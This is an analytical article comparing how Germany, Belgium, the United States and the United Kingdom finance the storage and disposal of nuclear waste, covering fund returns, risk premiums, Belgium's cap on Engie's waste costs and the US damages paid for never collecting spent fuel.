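Their model first simulates the search for a site. It picks a duration for each phase from BGE's ranges, treating the shorter and longer versions as equally likely. It then adds random delays based on BGE's list of possible problems, how likely each is and how many months it would add. Across 300,000 runs, the earliest date for a site decision was 2043, the median was 2058 and the latest was 2072. By their estimate, disposal would be complete about 40 years after the site decision.

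The model then turns each timeline into a series of yearly bills. It starts with the cost estimates from the 2015 audit, updates them with actual spending from federal budgets, and raises them by the same 3.6% a year that the 2017 price assumed. It takes out dismantling, which the operators still pay for, and adds storage costs and new casks for every timeline that runs late. The fund's balance changes each year according to a simple rule:

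**balance this year = balance last year × (1 + return) − costs this year**

The computer tries different returns to find the lowest one that keeps the fund solvent. It can also hold the return fixed and find the smallest one-off payment at the end of 2024 that would keep it solvent.

The paper's seven scenarios fall into three groups. The first follows the legal timetable, with disposal between 2050 and 2080. The second adds the simulated delays and leaves the waste in its present stores. The third combines the delays with a move to consolidated interim storage.

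| Result | Range |
|---|---|
| Required return with delays and the present stores | 5.91% to 6.35% |
| Required return across all the delayed scenarios | 5.54% to 6.63% |
| One-off payment instead of a higher return | €11.25 billion to €31.07 billion |
| KENFO's original target return | 3.7% |

The lowest and highest required returns both come from scenarios with consolidated storage, so moving the waste could save money or cost more. The peer-reviewed version, Awawda and Wimmers's *The Financial Risks of Delays in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2026), puts the required return at 5.91% to 6.63%. KENFO earned more than 6% in each year from 2023 to 2025. But averaging that much for most of a century would be difficult with more than a third of the money in bonds, and a loss like the one in 2022 can quickly erase several years of gains.

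### How far to trust the model

In the model, a return is high enough only if the fund does not run short on any simulated timeline, including those with very slow searches. A government willing to accept some risk of a shortfall could plan with a lower return.

In the model, the fund must also pay each year's costs from assets it can sell quickly, and the share of these assets falls from 70% of the portfolio to 40% over time. KENFO currently plans to keep about 70% in such assets. The difference probably has little effect on the results, because the rule matters only when a single year's costs approach 40% of the whole fund, which should happen only near the end.

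The cost data are a more serious weakness. The 2015 audit relied on the operators' own estimates for a repository at Gorleben, using a design that Awawda and Wimmers describe as already at least a decade out of date. BGE ruled out Gorleben in 2020. Another site may have different rock and need a different design, which could raise or lower the cost. Awawda and Wimmers used the audit because they knew of no other comprehensive public estimate. Their results show how delay affects an old set of costs, but not whether those costs were right.

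Several omissions suggest that the true costs could be higher. The model does not include delays at Konrad. It also assumes that KENFO's duty to pay ends when the repository closes, although Germany plans to monitor the site for at least 500 years afterwards and has not decided whether the fund should contribute. The authors add no reserve for unexpected costs, so they describe their results as minimum figures. However, they also leave out possible savings from better technology.

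The assumed growth in costs matters even more, and it could also be too low. In 2007 the ministry estimated that closing Morsleben, an old East German repository that KENFO does not pay for, would cost €1.2 billion, give or take 30%. It has since updated the estimate for construction prices and now puts the remaining closure work at €3.7 billion. That is an increase of more than 6% a year, compared with the 3.6% in the model. One project is weak evidence about the rest of the century, and construction prices rose unusually fast in the early 2020s. But if repository costs grew at anything like Morsleben's rate for long, even a 6% return would not be enough.

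KENFO, by contrast, calculates that a return of 3.97% will cover its projected costs, about two percentage points less than the model requires. Both calculations assume the same starting capital, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions about future costs and their timing. Universal Asset Owners reports that KENFO regularly reviews its cost estimates and payment schedule, which gives it more recent information than the 2015 audit. However, Awawda and Wimmers found no public study of whether the fund will have enough money. Until KENFO or the ministry publishes a full cost forecast, outsiders cannot tell whether the model is too pessimistic or the target too low.

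### How much of the risk premium is left

The ministry's report confirms that the base amount assumed a return of 4.58% a year. If the fund earns less, part of the 35.47% premium has to make up the difference.

Suppose the average euro leaves the fund 36 years after the 2017 payment, in about 2053. At 4.58%, a euro would grow 5.0-fold by then, but at 3.7% it would grow only 3.7-fold. The first figure is about 36% larger than the second, which is almost exactly the size of the premium. The whole €6.2 billion would therefore go to replacing lost investment income. The table shows how much would be left for higher costs at different returns.

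| Average return over 36 years | Room for costs above the 2017 forecast |
|---|---|
| 4.58% (assumed in the price) | 35% |
| 3.97% (current target) | about 10% |
| 3.7% (original target) | none |
| 3.2% (achieved from 2017 to 2025) | the fund covers only 84% of the forecast |

The result depends on when the money is spent. If it is spent after 28 years on average, a 3.7% return still leaves room for costs to rise by about 7%. Under the legal timetable, however, disposal of high-level waste would not begin until 2050.

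This calculation probably explains why KENFO could begin with a target so far below 4.58%. The premium gave it more money than the forecast costs required, so it could earn less and still break even. But a fund that plans to earn 3.7% has already used the premium to cover weaker returns, so any extra cost from delay, new casks or a more expensive design would create a shortfall.

### Who pays if the money runs out

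The operators paid to be released from liability, so the federal government must cover any shortfall. Bontrup also expects taxpayers to pay any costs that continue after 2099.

According to the ministry's report, the state expects KENFO to earn enough to cover the costs on which the 2017 payment was based. This gives little indication of whether the fund can also cover the rise in costs since then. The report puts the total cost of nuclear clean-up in Germany up to 2099 at about €170 billion, including dismantling and future price increases. It reaches this figure by applying the growth rates from the 2015 audit and does not include a new estimate for a repository that opens decades late.

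Awawda and Wimmers recommend that the government act early, either by speeding up the search or by putting more money into the fund. Adding money would require a change in the law. Germany has no equivalent of Switzerland's five-yearly cost reviews. The next chance to revisit the figures may come after BGE proposes its regions at the end of 2027, when the ministry expects to be able to make a first estimate of the cost of exploring them.

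Waiting would shift the burden of any shortfall from people paying in the 2020s, who largely used the electricity, to people paying in the 2070s, who were born long after the last reactor closed. The gap would not necessarily grow in real terms, since the fund's returns and its costs may grow at about the same rate.

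## How does Belgium's cap on Engie's waste costs work?

Engie, the French energy group that runs Belgium's reactors, agreed to pay €15 billion in 2022 money. In return, the Belgian state takes over the cost of storing and disposing of the waste from all seven reactors. The payment covers only a set quantity of waste, packaged to agreed standards, and Engie owes more if it delivers more. The price includes a risk premium of 52.83%, compared with 35.47% in Germany, which gives Belgium more protection against poor investment returns. But the underlying cost estimate is for a repository that has no site yet, and it assumes that building costs will rise no faster than general inflation.

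### Two reactors in exchange for a final bill

A 2003 law limited Belgian reactors to 40 years of operation, so the last two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, were due to close in 2025. Engie's strategy from 2020 was to leave nuclear power in Belgium, and it stopped all studies of longer operation. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government wanted to run both reactors for ten more years to reduce the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Engie was in a strong bargaining position because its subsidiary Electrabel was the only company operating reactors in Belgium.

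Engie asked for an end to open-ended waste bills. According to the European Commission's 2024 decision to open a state aid investigation, the company made clear from the start that it would not consider running its reactors longer without a solution for the cost of waste. Under the existing rules, its subsidiary Electrabel paid a fee for each package of waste it delivered to the national waste agency, NIRAS/ONDRAF. If the fees later proved too low, the agency could ask for more, even decades after the reactors had stopped earning money.

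The sums Electrabel had to set aside were also growing. Belgium's regulator for nuclear provisions, CPN/CNV, reviews them every three years. The discount rate for these provisions fell from 5% in 2005 to 3.5% at the end of 2018, and the rate for spent fuel had fallen to 3% by the end of 2022. For a bill due in 30 years, a cut from 5% to 3% raises the sum needed today by 78%.

The government had its own reason to want a lump sum. Under the old system, Electrabel would have paid most of the fees while dismantling its plants, and those for spent fuel only after 2050. If the company had failed before then, the state would have had to pay. A payment in the 2020s removes that risk for the waste it covers.

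The two sides agreed on the main terms in mid-2023 and signed the full contracts on 13 December 2023. Parliament approved the necessary laws on 18 April 2024. One amended the 2003 phase-out law, and another, the Phoenix law, contains the cap and the fees for extra waste. Two more created public bodies: Hedera, which manages the waste money, and BE-WATT, which holds the state's stake in the two extended reactors. BE-WATT and Electrabel each own half of BE-NUC, a joint venture that owns about 90% of both reactors. Luminus, a subsidiary of the French utility EDF, owns the rest.

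The European Commission had doubts about parts of the package, including the lump sum, but approved it on 21 February 2025. The parties closed the deal in March, and Engie made the first payment. The second payment came due after the reactors restarted. Tihange 3 rejoined the grid on 10 July 2025 and Doel 4 on 8 October.

### What Engie paid, and when

Belgium sorts its waste by how radioactive it is and how long it stays that way. Each category has its own lump sum.

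| Category | Type of waste | Planned disposal | Lump sum, 2022 money | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low or intermediate activity, short-lived | Surface facility at Dessel | €3.5 billion | Restart of the two reactors |
| B | Low or intermediate activity, long-lived | Deep repository | €1 billion | Closing of the deal |
| C | High activity, including spent fuel | Deep repository | €10.5 billion | Closing of the deal |

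All three sums grow by 3% a year from 31 December 2022 until payment. With this indexation, the €11.5 billion due at closing had grown to about €12.3 billion by mid-March 2025, and the €3.5 billion for category A had grown to about €3.8 billion by October, for a total of about €16 billion. News reports usually quote the amounts before indexation. For example, The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid* gives the second payment as €3.5 billion, and World Nuclear News' *Deal finalised for Belgian reactor restarts in November* gives the total as €15 billion.

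The 3% indexation matches the discount rate used to set the price. Delaying a payment therefore increased it by the amount the state expected to earn on the money, so neither side gained from a delay. Tying the category A payment to the restart also gave Engie a reason to finish the work on the reactors, because it could not complete the transfer until they restarted.

Synatom, a separate company that holds the provisions for Belgium's nuclear operators, already had €8.78 billion of the €15 billion on its books at the end of 2022. Electrabel and the co-owners of its reactors had to add the other €6.22 billion, which consisted of the risk premium and €1.03 billion in provisions for waste from daily operation. Two EDF companies, Luminus and EDF Belgium, therefore pay part of the bill as co-owners. EDF Belgium owns half of Tihange 1.

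### From an estimate of €6.8 billion to a price of €15 billion

Like Germany, Belgium started from the provisions in the operator's accounts, which stood at €18.2 billion at the end of 2022 and covered both dismantling and waste. The parties assigned €8.4 billion to tasks that Electrabel would keep and €9.8 billion to tasks that would move to the state. The €9.8 billion became the base amount. The European Commission's *Decyzja Komisji (UE) 2025/2370* (2025), the Polish text of the final approval, breaks this amount down further.

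| € million, end of 2022 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | 1,465 | 496 | 4,797 | 6,758 |
| Contingencies | 145 | 179 | 2,732 | 3,056 |
| Base amount | 1,611 | 675 | 7,528 | 9,815 |
| Risk premium | 1,889 | 325 | 2,972 | 5,185 |
| Lump sum | 3,500 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 15,000 |
| Premium as a share of the base amount | 117% | 48% | 39% | 53% |

The price contains two layers of protection. The contingencies, which were already in the provisions, add 45% to the estimated cost, and the premium adds 53% to that total. Engie and its partners are therefore paying about €2.20 for every euro of the original estimate.

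This makes it hard to compare premiums between countries. A 35% premium on a cautious estimate can protect a state better than a 53% premium on an optimistic one. Belgium argued that its 52.83% premium was generous because it exceeded both Germany's 35.47% and the 34% to 43% range that Germany had presented as plausible for its own deal, but this comparison means little unless the two base amounts contain similar margins.

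Surprisingly, the percentage premium is by far the highest for category A, the least dangerous waste, which already has a planned site. It is lowest for category C, high-level waste and spent fuel, which needs a repository that has no site yet. This is partly because the base amount for category C already included contingencies equal to 57% of the estimated cost, compared with 10% for category A. With contingencies and premiums combined, the lump sums are 2.4 times the estimated cost for category A, 2.0 times for B and 2.2 times for C.

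### Why the negotiators chose 3%

The Belgian price uses a discount rate of 3% a year, made up of 2% inflation and a real return of 1%. Germany assumed a higher return, 4.58%, but it also assumed that nuclear costs would grow by about 3.6% a year, compared with 2% in Belgium. In both countries, the money therefore has to grow about one percentage point faster than the costs. The Belgian fund can meet that target with safer investments, provided nuclear costs rise no faster than consumer prices.

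CPN/CNV, the provisions regulator, had advised more caution in March 2023. It pointed out that after the transfer it could no longer correct the discount rate, as its three-yearly reviews had always allowed. It also cited a Bank of England study that found very long-term interest rates had been falling since the 14th century. It proposed a rate of 3.17% for the first 30 years, based on Belgian government bond yields, and 2.17% for the next 30, when the largest bills for the deep repository would fall due.

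A consultant later calculated that, with the regulator's figures, a single rate of 2.82% would give the same result. For a bill due in 30 years, using 2.82% instead of 3% raises the sum needed today by about 5%, or roughly €0.5 billion on the whole base amount. With bond yields from December 2023, when the parties signed, the same method gave 3.23%, which Belgium took as evidence that 3% was cautious. Belgium also cited the EU insurance supervisor's long-term rate of 3.45%, although it called that benchmark optimistic.

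The calculation is better evidence that the method is unstable. Between March and December 2023 the equivalent rate moved by 0.4 percentage points, enough to change the value of a bill due in 30 years by about 13%, although nothing about the waste had changed. The government said it fixed one rate because the talks lasted a year and a half and both sides needed a predictable figure. Fixing the rate was a sensible way to finish the negotiation, but it does not show that 3% is right for the next century.

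The regulator also worried that Belgian construction costs, measured by an index called ABEX, could rise faster than the European Central Bank's 2% inflation target. The government replied that ABEX tracks the cost of houses, that gaps between it and consumer prices are temporary, and that the contingencies already allow for more expensive nuclear facilities. The government is right that an index of housing costs is a poor guide to the cost of a repository, but nuclear construction costs could rise either more slowly or faster than housing costs. The estimated cost of closing Germany's Morsleben repository has risen by more than 6% a year, which suggests that faster growth is a real possibility.

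### How Belgium built the premium

Belgium based its premium on a list of things that could go wrong, whereas Germany divided one total by another. In March 2023, Belgium's waste agency wrote a confidential technical note on the risks that the state would take over. The agency looked for costs that were "less likely than not" and were therefore left out of the provisions, and the negotiators then priced them.

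| Component of the premium | € billion |
|---|---|
| A costlier or deeper repository | about 4.0 |
| Longer operation of storage buildings and other storage risks | about 0.5 |
| Category A waste that the surface facility might not accept as it is | 0.9 |
| A recent cut in decommissioning provisions that the government chose not to pass on | 0.64 |
| Risks that Electrabel agreed to deal with itself | −0.5 |

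These rounded figures add up to about €5.5 billion, somewhat more than the €5.03 billion to €5.13 billion the government calculated. The parties then settled on €5.185 billion because it brought the total to exactly €15 billion. This rounding raised the price by at least €52 million.

The repository is the most important item, and the provisions are based on it costing €12 billion, with the seven reactors accounting for about 55% of that. This is a median estimate, so the real cost is as likely to be higher as lower. The premium covers the reactors' share of the difference between the median and the 70th percentile, the figure that the cost should have a 70% chance of staying below. It also covers the extra cost of digging to 600 metres instead of 400.

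Even if the agency's model is accurate, this leaves a 30% chance that construction will cost more than the first of these allowances covers. The UK's ceiling for new reactors is meant to leave a much smaller chance. The model may also be wrong, because it describes a hypothetical repository in clay at an unknown location, which would take waste from 2070 and finish in 2135. Germany's estimates were for a specific site, Gorleben, but BGE still had to abandon them when it ruled the site out.

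The negotiators also dealt with some risks by giving Electrabel extra duties in exchange for a premium about €0.5 billion lower. Electrabel must deliver all its waste in a stable, treated form and develop any treatment methods this requires. It must move spent fuel from cooling pools into dry casks, build a new store for them and take down the old one. It must also pay for a new building if one type of category B container needs it. Assigning such duties is often better than charging a higher price, because only the operator can control these costs.

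### A lump sum for a limited quantity

The €15 billion buys a fixed number of volume credits in each category. A credit is based on a cubic metre of waste for category A and a metre of tunnel in the planned repository for category C. The totals come from the 2022 waste inventory and cover all the waste the seven reactors would have produced if they had all closed on time. Nobody will know the actual quantity until Electrabel has packaged all the waste.

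The number of credits a package uses depends on its size and on a conversion factor for its type. A package that may need further treatment after the transfer uses more credits than a safer one of the same size, which gives Electrabel a reason to produce packages that are unlikely to need such treatment.

When a category's credits run out, Hedera charges a fee for each additional one:

**fee per extra credit = ½ × (lump sum ÷ number of credits + cost of handling one more credit)**

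Suppose the €3.5 billion for category A covers 35,000 credits and each additional credit costs the state €60,000 (the credit count and unit cost are invented). The average price under the cap is €100,000 per credit, so the fee for each additional credit is €80,000. If Electrabel delivers 36,000 credits' worth of waste, it pays another €80 million, while the state's costs rise by €60 million. If it delivers only 33,000, it gets no refund. The state keeps any surplus from smaller volumes or lower costs.

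The lump sum already covers fixed costs, such as a repository's access shafts, and the government chose the average so that the operator would not pay for them twice. But the fee covers the state's costs only while an extra credit costs no more than the average one. If an extra credit cost €140,000 in this example, the fee would be €120,000, and the state would lose €20,000 on each. This could happen if the additional waste filled the planned repository and the agency had to extend it.

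The fees rise by 3% a year from the end of 2022, like the lump sums. In the example, a credit that costs €80,000 in 2022 money would cost about €144,000 in 2042. If handling costs rise faster than 3% a year, the fees will gradually fall behind.

Belgium presents the credits as an incentive to produce less waste. They work best when the total is likely to end up near the limit. An operator that expects to stay well below it gains nothing by saving another credit, because unused credits are not refunded. A partial refund would have preserved the incentive at every level of waste, but it would have required the state to give up part of its surplus.

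The €15 billion does not cover waste from the ten extra years of operation, which BE-NUC and Luminus pay for separately. The European Commission's final decision puts the cost at about €0.9 million per spent fuel assembly in 2022 prices, with about €0.3 million for on-site storage and €0.6 million for the fee to Hedera. The state shares in these costs because it owns half of BE-NUC.

### When responsibility passes

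Even after the lump sum is paid, the state takes over a waste package only if it meets the acceptance criteria. Belgian documents call these contractual transfer criteria, and a royal decree of July 2024 sets them out. Electrabel pays for all the work needed to meet them and remains responsible for any package that fails. It must also give the waste agency what it knows about each package, including technical drawings and computer models, because the agency will need this information long after Electrabel's engineers have retired.

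The criteria also protect Engie. The surface facility at Dessel does not exist yet, and its own conditions for accepting waste may change before it opens. If the facility refuses a package that the state has already taken over, the state has to pay for further treatment. The €0.9 billion in the premium is meant to cover this risk. Germany similarly fixed its packaging standard in 2017 and left the cost of most later changes to the public.

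Dismantling may turn up unexpected materials. The agreement places any type of waste that was not in the inventory on 31 December 2022 in a separate group, category X, which Electrabel can transfer only after the two sides agree on technical conditions and a price. The cap therefore covers known types of waste up to a known quantity. Engie still bears the risk of unexpected problems inside its own plants, while the state bears the risk of those that arise in storage and disposal.

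### Hedera and the return it needs

Hedera is a public institution that answers directly to parliament. The law requires Hedera to keep the money separate from the general budget and spend it only on storing and disposing of the transferred waste, so a future government cannot use it to cover a deficit. An investment committee advises Hedera's managers and includes three independent financial experts and a representative of the national debt agency.

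Hedera also has some control over costs. Every five years, the waste agency must submit a plan with a budget, which Hedera can approve or reject after hearing from the provisions regulator. The agency must then submit a detailed plan each year. Hedera pays an invoice only if it fits the plans and reflects costs the agency has incurred. These checks may restrain spending, but geology and safety rules still set a minimum cost for the repository.

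The discount rate implies that Hedera must earn at least 3% a year for the base amount to be enough. The government expects Hedera to earn more, citing EDF, which holds a similar portfolio for its own nuclear costs and expects to earn more than 4.5% a year over the next 20 years.

The premium lowers the return the fund needs. Suppose Hedera pays out the average euro 30 years after the end of 2022, the figure Belgium uses for spent fuel. The table shows the return at which the whole €15 billion would be just enough.

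| Growth in costs each year | Return Hedera needs |
|---|---|
| 2% (assumed in Belgium's price) | about 1.6% |
| 3.6% (assumed in Germany's price) | about 3.1% |
| 6% (roughly the rate at Morsleben) | about 5.5% |

In each case, Hedera can earn almost half a percentage point less than cost growth and still cover its costs. With the same timing, Germany's fund, KENFO, would have to earn about as much as costs grow, so Belgium negotiated the safer price. KENFO's return of 3.2% a year up to the end of 2025 would have been just enough for Hedera under German cost growth. But at that return, the €5.2 billion premium would all go toward making up for low earnings, leaving nothing for its main purpose, which was to cover a repository that turns out to be more expensive from the start.

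### What Engie still has to pay for

Electrabel remains responsible for dismantling all seven reactors and preparing the waste for transfer. At the end of 2022, its provisions for these tasks were €8.4 billion, of which €6.7 billion was for dismantling and €1.7 billion for managing spent fuel before the handover. These costs are not capped, so if the work costs more or the investments behind the provisions lose value, Electrabel and its co-owners have to make up the difference.

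The extension raised the cost of dismantling, because work at Doel and Tihange now has to fit around two operating reactors. The government had asked for the extension, so it agreed to cover the extra cost with a fixed payment. The two sides could not agree on the amount, so the provisions regulator decided it. The published decision gives only a range of €100 million to €500 million. If the extra work costs more than the payment, Electrabel pays the difference.

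The large payment to Hedera could have left Electrabel too weak to finish the dismantling. Engie has therefore given an unlimited guarantee that it cannot cancel. It covers dismantling, the fees for extra waste and the repayment of Electrabel's loans with Synatom. Engie must pay even while it disputes a claim. Electrabel also had to retain at least €4 billion of assets when the deal closed. The threshold at which the regulator must approve withdrawals of capital has fallen from €750 million to between €150 million and €250 million, depending on how much of the loans Electrabel has repaid.

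In return, Engie was allowed to move Electrabel's businesses outside Europe beyond the regulator's reach, on the grounds that the waste payment had reduced the risk those businesses helped to cover. The state gave up a claim on a wider group of Electrabel's assets in exchange for cash in Hedera and a guarantee from Engie, its parent company. This is a good exchange for the state as long as Engie remains solvent.

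The agreement also protects Engie against changes in Belgian law. If the federal government or parliament adopts rules that target nuclear operators and worsen the deal for Engie, the state must compensate the company for its direct losses. The state does not have to compensate Engie when it is only carrying out European or international law, unless it actively promoted the change. German operators sought similar protection through their 2017 contract, but the Belgian clause is more explicit about who pays.

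### A possible state purchase of all seven reactors

On 30 April 2026 the government announced exclusive talks with Engie about buying its entire nuclear business in Belgium. Belga News Agency's *Belgian government and Engie negotiate takeover of all nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that all dismantling work would stop in the meantime. By then five of the seven reactors had closed. The latest to close, Doel 2, went offline in December 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian government in talks to take over nuclear power plants*. The government wants to build new reactors and extend the operation of existing ones, which dismantling would gradually make impossible.

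The purchase would reverse the division of duties agreed in 2023. Nuclear Engineering International's *Belgium moves toward nuclear takeover* lists the reactors, their staff, the nuclear subsidiaries and all related liabilities, including dismantling, as part of the purchase. The state would then be responsible for the whole end-of-life liability, from the start of dismantling to the closure of the repository. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends the opposite for decommissioning.

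The parties have signed a letter of intent, which does not oblige either to complete a deal. It gave them until 1 October 2026 to agree on heads of terms, an outline of the main conditions, while the state examined the business in detail. A sale would also require final contracts and approval from regulators, including the nuclear safety authority.

The price will be difficult to settle. Engie says the parties intend the sale not to unduly improve or worsen its overall financial position. Engie could do this by handing over assets equal to its provisions for dismantling, which would leave its accounts looking much the same. But it would also be freed from the risk of future cost overruns without paying anything for that protection. Under the 2023 agreement, the price of removing that risk for waste was €5.2 billion.

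If the parties applied the same 52.83% to the €8.4 billion in provisions that Electrabel kept, the premium would be about €4.4 billion. That is probably too much, because dismantling starts sooner than a deep repository and its cost is easier to predict. But a premium of zero would be hard to justify while Engie's guarantee for this work has no upper limit. The discount rate matters less here than for waste. Electrabel calculates its €6.7 billion in dismantling provisions with a 2.5% discount rate and an average term of 11.4 years, so a rate one percentage point lower would add about €0.8 billion.

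The parties must also value the reactors. Doel 4 and Tihange 3 have ten years of supported income ahead. The five closed reactors are mainly a liability unless the state can restart some of them, an option Engie had no plans to use. The dispute over the extra dismantling costs shows how easily such estimates differ, even for a sum below €500 million.

A purchase would leave the €15 billion in Hedera, but it would weaken the rules that limit what the money must cover. A state-owned operator would prepare packages for a state agency to accept. If it produced too much waste, it would pay the fee to another public body, and taxpayers would bear the cost either way.

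## What do other countries' arrangements show about price and timing?

Germany and Belgium each agreed on a final price decades before anyone could know what a repository would cost. The United States took the money first and then failed to collect the waste, which has cost taxpayers $12.2 billion in damages so far. The United Kingdom has put £10.7 billion of public money into a fund for its existing reactors, and it plans to wait about 30 years before pricing the waste from new ones. Switzerland and Sweden never set a final price, so they keep adjusting the bill and never release the operator from it. Under EU law on storing carbon dioxide underground, the state takes over only when the evidence shows that the gas is staying in place. Setting the price later involves less guesswork, but the state then depends for longer on the operator's ability to pay.

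### American utilities paid, but the government never collected the waste

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, utilities paid in instalments to transfer liability for their spent fuel, contributing 0.1 cent to the Nuclear Waste Fund for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. In return, the Department of Energy had to begin disposing of the fuel by 31 January 1998. Judge Tjoflat (2002), in *Alabama Power Company v. United States Department of Energy*, quotes the Act's promise that utilities that pay the fee have "no further financial obligation" for long-term storage and disposal.

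The Act also required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee would bring in too much or too little, and to propose a change if so. By 2002 no secretary had ever proposed one, and an appeals court had compared the secretary to Goldilocks for always finding the fee just right. By 2014 the fee was still 0.1 cent, and inflation had cut its real value by more than half.

The planned US repository never opened. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study in 1987 and approved it in 2002. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which contains background notes for a congressional hearing, reports that the nuclear regulator found in 2015 that the licence application met its safety requirements. Congress has not funded the rest of the licensing process, and Yucca Mountain was still the only authorised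 candidate in August 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). More than 99,000 tons of spent fuel therefore remain at 75 sites in 33 states, and about a quarter of those sites no longer have a working reactor.

The department first argued that it had no duty to take the utilities' fuel until it had a repository, but a court rejected this in 1996. It then called the delay unavoidable, which would have excused it under the contract, but in 1997 the same court told it to stop making that argument. In 2000 another court allowed the utilities to sue for ordinary damages.

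The department then offered one utility, Exelon, a discount on its future fees if it dropped its claim. Other utilities objected because the discount would have used money meant for disposal and could have raised the fee for everyone. Tjoflat and his colleagues agreed with them in 2002 that the Nuclear Waste Fund could not pay for the government's own breach of contract. Taxpayers pay the damages instead, through the Judgment Fund, a permanent account for claims against the government.

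The figures below combine data from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* with the damages in its *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025).

| Item, up to 30 September 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fees and interest from utilities since 1983 | 21.8 |
| Government payments for military waste | 3.8 |
| Investment income and other revenue | 37.3 |
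| Spending, mostly on Yucca Mountain and other work for a first repository | −11.5 |
| Balance of the Nuclear Waste Fund | 51.4 |
| Damages that taxpayers have already paid | 12.2 |
| Damages that the department still expects | 38.6 to 44.3 |

The total cost of the breach is between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion, about as much as the fund's balance. That money compensates utilities for storing fuel that the government should have removed, and none of it pays for disposal. In the 2025 financial year, the fund earned $1.9 billion and the waste programme spent $22 million.

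Even the higher estimate may be too low. It is based on an opening date for an interim store, which the department cannot build unless Congress changes the law and keeps providing money. If reactors run longer than expected, they will also produce more fuel to store.

In November 2013 a court ordered the secretary to reduce the fee to zero until the government complied with the Act or Congress enacted a new plan. The department stopped collecting it on 16 May 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Zero day for US nuclear waste fee*. The fee had raised about $750 million a year, so by the end of 2026 the government will have forgone more than $9 billion. Reactors still produce about 2,000 tons of spent fuel a year, which the government must still dispose of.

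The damages have compensated the utilities but have not gotten the waste moved. One likely reason is that the Judgment Fund pays them automatically. The bill reached $1.1 billion in 2025, but the department did not have to cut anything else to pay it, and Congress did not have to vote on it.

The US government has reduced its financial exposure for new reactors. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) describes a contract that the Department of Energy began using about 17 years ago. The department has until ten years after a reactor's licence expires to finish collecting its spent fuel, which is about 70 years after a typical reactor starts up. Damages for missing that date cannot exceed $5 million a year in 2008 dollars. The contract also excuses delays caused by "acts or inaction of Congress", which could remove the government's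 liability altogether if Congress never funds a repository.

Bowen and Ponangi found no public explanation for these changes. They understand why the department wanted to limit its losses but argue that it now has almost no financial reason to act. Operators who pay a state to take over a liability therefore need to know what happens if the state fails to do so. A separate fund is not enough, because the American fund still has its money but there is still no repository.

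In January 2026 the department invited states to host campuses that could combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal. By September six states had signed memoranda with the department that commit them only to exploring the idea.

### Britain's existing reactors needed more public money

The UK government set up the Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 1996, the year it privatised the nuclear operator British Energy. The fund pays to decommission eight power stations and covers part of the cost of managing their spent fuel. It began with £223 million, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025). EDF bought the stations in 2009 and still contributes, but the government guarantees to cover any shortfall.

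Under the guarantee, the government added £5.07 billion to the fund in July 2020 and £5.61 billion in March 2022. The National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022) attributes the 2020 payment to low investment returns and a rise of more than £2 billion in estimated costs. The estimated liabilities had almost doubled in real terms since 2004–05.

The £10.7 billion overstates the net loss to taxpayers, although the increase in decommissioning costs was real. Much of the 2022 payment should eventually go back to the Treasury, because the fund asked for it mainly after the government decided to raise corporation tax, which the fund pays on its returns. Those returns were low partly because about 80% of the fund is in the National Loans Fund, a Treasury account that paid almost no interest until rates rose in 2022. The Treasury had cheap use of the money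 for years and then had to help make up the shortfall.

EDF's contributions are too small to close this gap. In 2024–25 the company paid in £29 million, while the fund paid out about £600 million.

The original agreements also gave EDF little reason to save money, because the fund reimbursed all its qualifying costs. In 2021 the government agreed on new terms for the seven stations with advanced gas-cooled reactors. EDF removes the fuel and can gain or lose up to £100 million depending on its performance. The state then takes back each station and dismantles it.

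A closed station costs about £140 million a year to run while it still contains fuel, but only £25 million to £35 million once the fuel has gone, so removing the fuel a year sooner saves more than £100 million per station. According to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund, EDF finished removing the fuel from the first station, Hunterston B, on time and within budget, and the station passed to the state's decommissioning body in April 2026. One station is limited evidence, but the result suggests that the operator should keep a financial stake in any work it controls.

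In March 2025 the fund held £20.7 billion, against £27.2 billion in future bills running until 2121. The investments have almost a century to grow, and the directors currently project a surplus, so the gap is not necessarily a problem. Their projection relies heavily on a £4.1 billion portfolio that includes infrastructure and private equity. They expect it to be worth more than £30 billion in today's money in about 30 years. Unless the fund moves more money into the portfolio, that would take growth of almost 7% a year above inflation. Over the past ten years it earned 6.9% a year before subtracting inflation. The government could easily face another request for money.

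### Britain will price waste from new reactors later

For new power stations, the UK government designed a method that sets the maximum price early and the actual price late. It works in four steps:

1. Before construction, the government and the operator sign a contract that sets a ceiling on the price of disposal.
2. The government gives the operator an expected price and revises it every five years. The operator must put aside enough money in an independent fund to pay it.
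3. About 30 years after the station starts generating electricity, the government sets the final price, which cannot exceed the ceiling.
4. The state takes responsibility for the waste under the contract and pays any costs above the final price.

The final price includes a risk premium, in case disposal costs more than the government expects when it sets that price, and a separate risk fee for the protection the ceiling gives.

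The method's worked examples, in 2008 prices, show how much room the ceiling leaves. The total cost includes a share of the repository's fixed costs, such as shafts and tunnels, while the additional cost includes only what the new waste would add to a repository the country needs anyway.

| Waste | Additional cost | Total cost | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel, per tonne of uranium | £193,000 | £312,000 | £978,000 |
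| Intermediate-level waste, per cubic metre | £9,000 | £14,500 | £48,400 |

Suppose that after 30 years the government estimates the cost of spent fuel at £600,000 a tonne, including the risk premium, and the risk fee is £20,000 (both figures are invented). The operator pays £620,000 a tonne. If the government's estimate is £1.2 million instead, the operator pays £978,000 and the state must cover at least the remaining £222,000 a tonne.

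The European Commission concluded that costs were "very unlikely" to exceed the ceiling, which was about three times the estimated cost, according to World Nuclear News' *European approval for UK waste disposal charges*. But in a 2011 report for Greenpeace UK, the nuclear analyst Ian Jackson argued that £978,000 might be too low to cover the government's costs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Estimating the disposal costs of spent fuel*.

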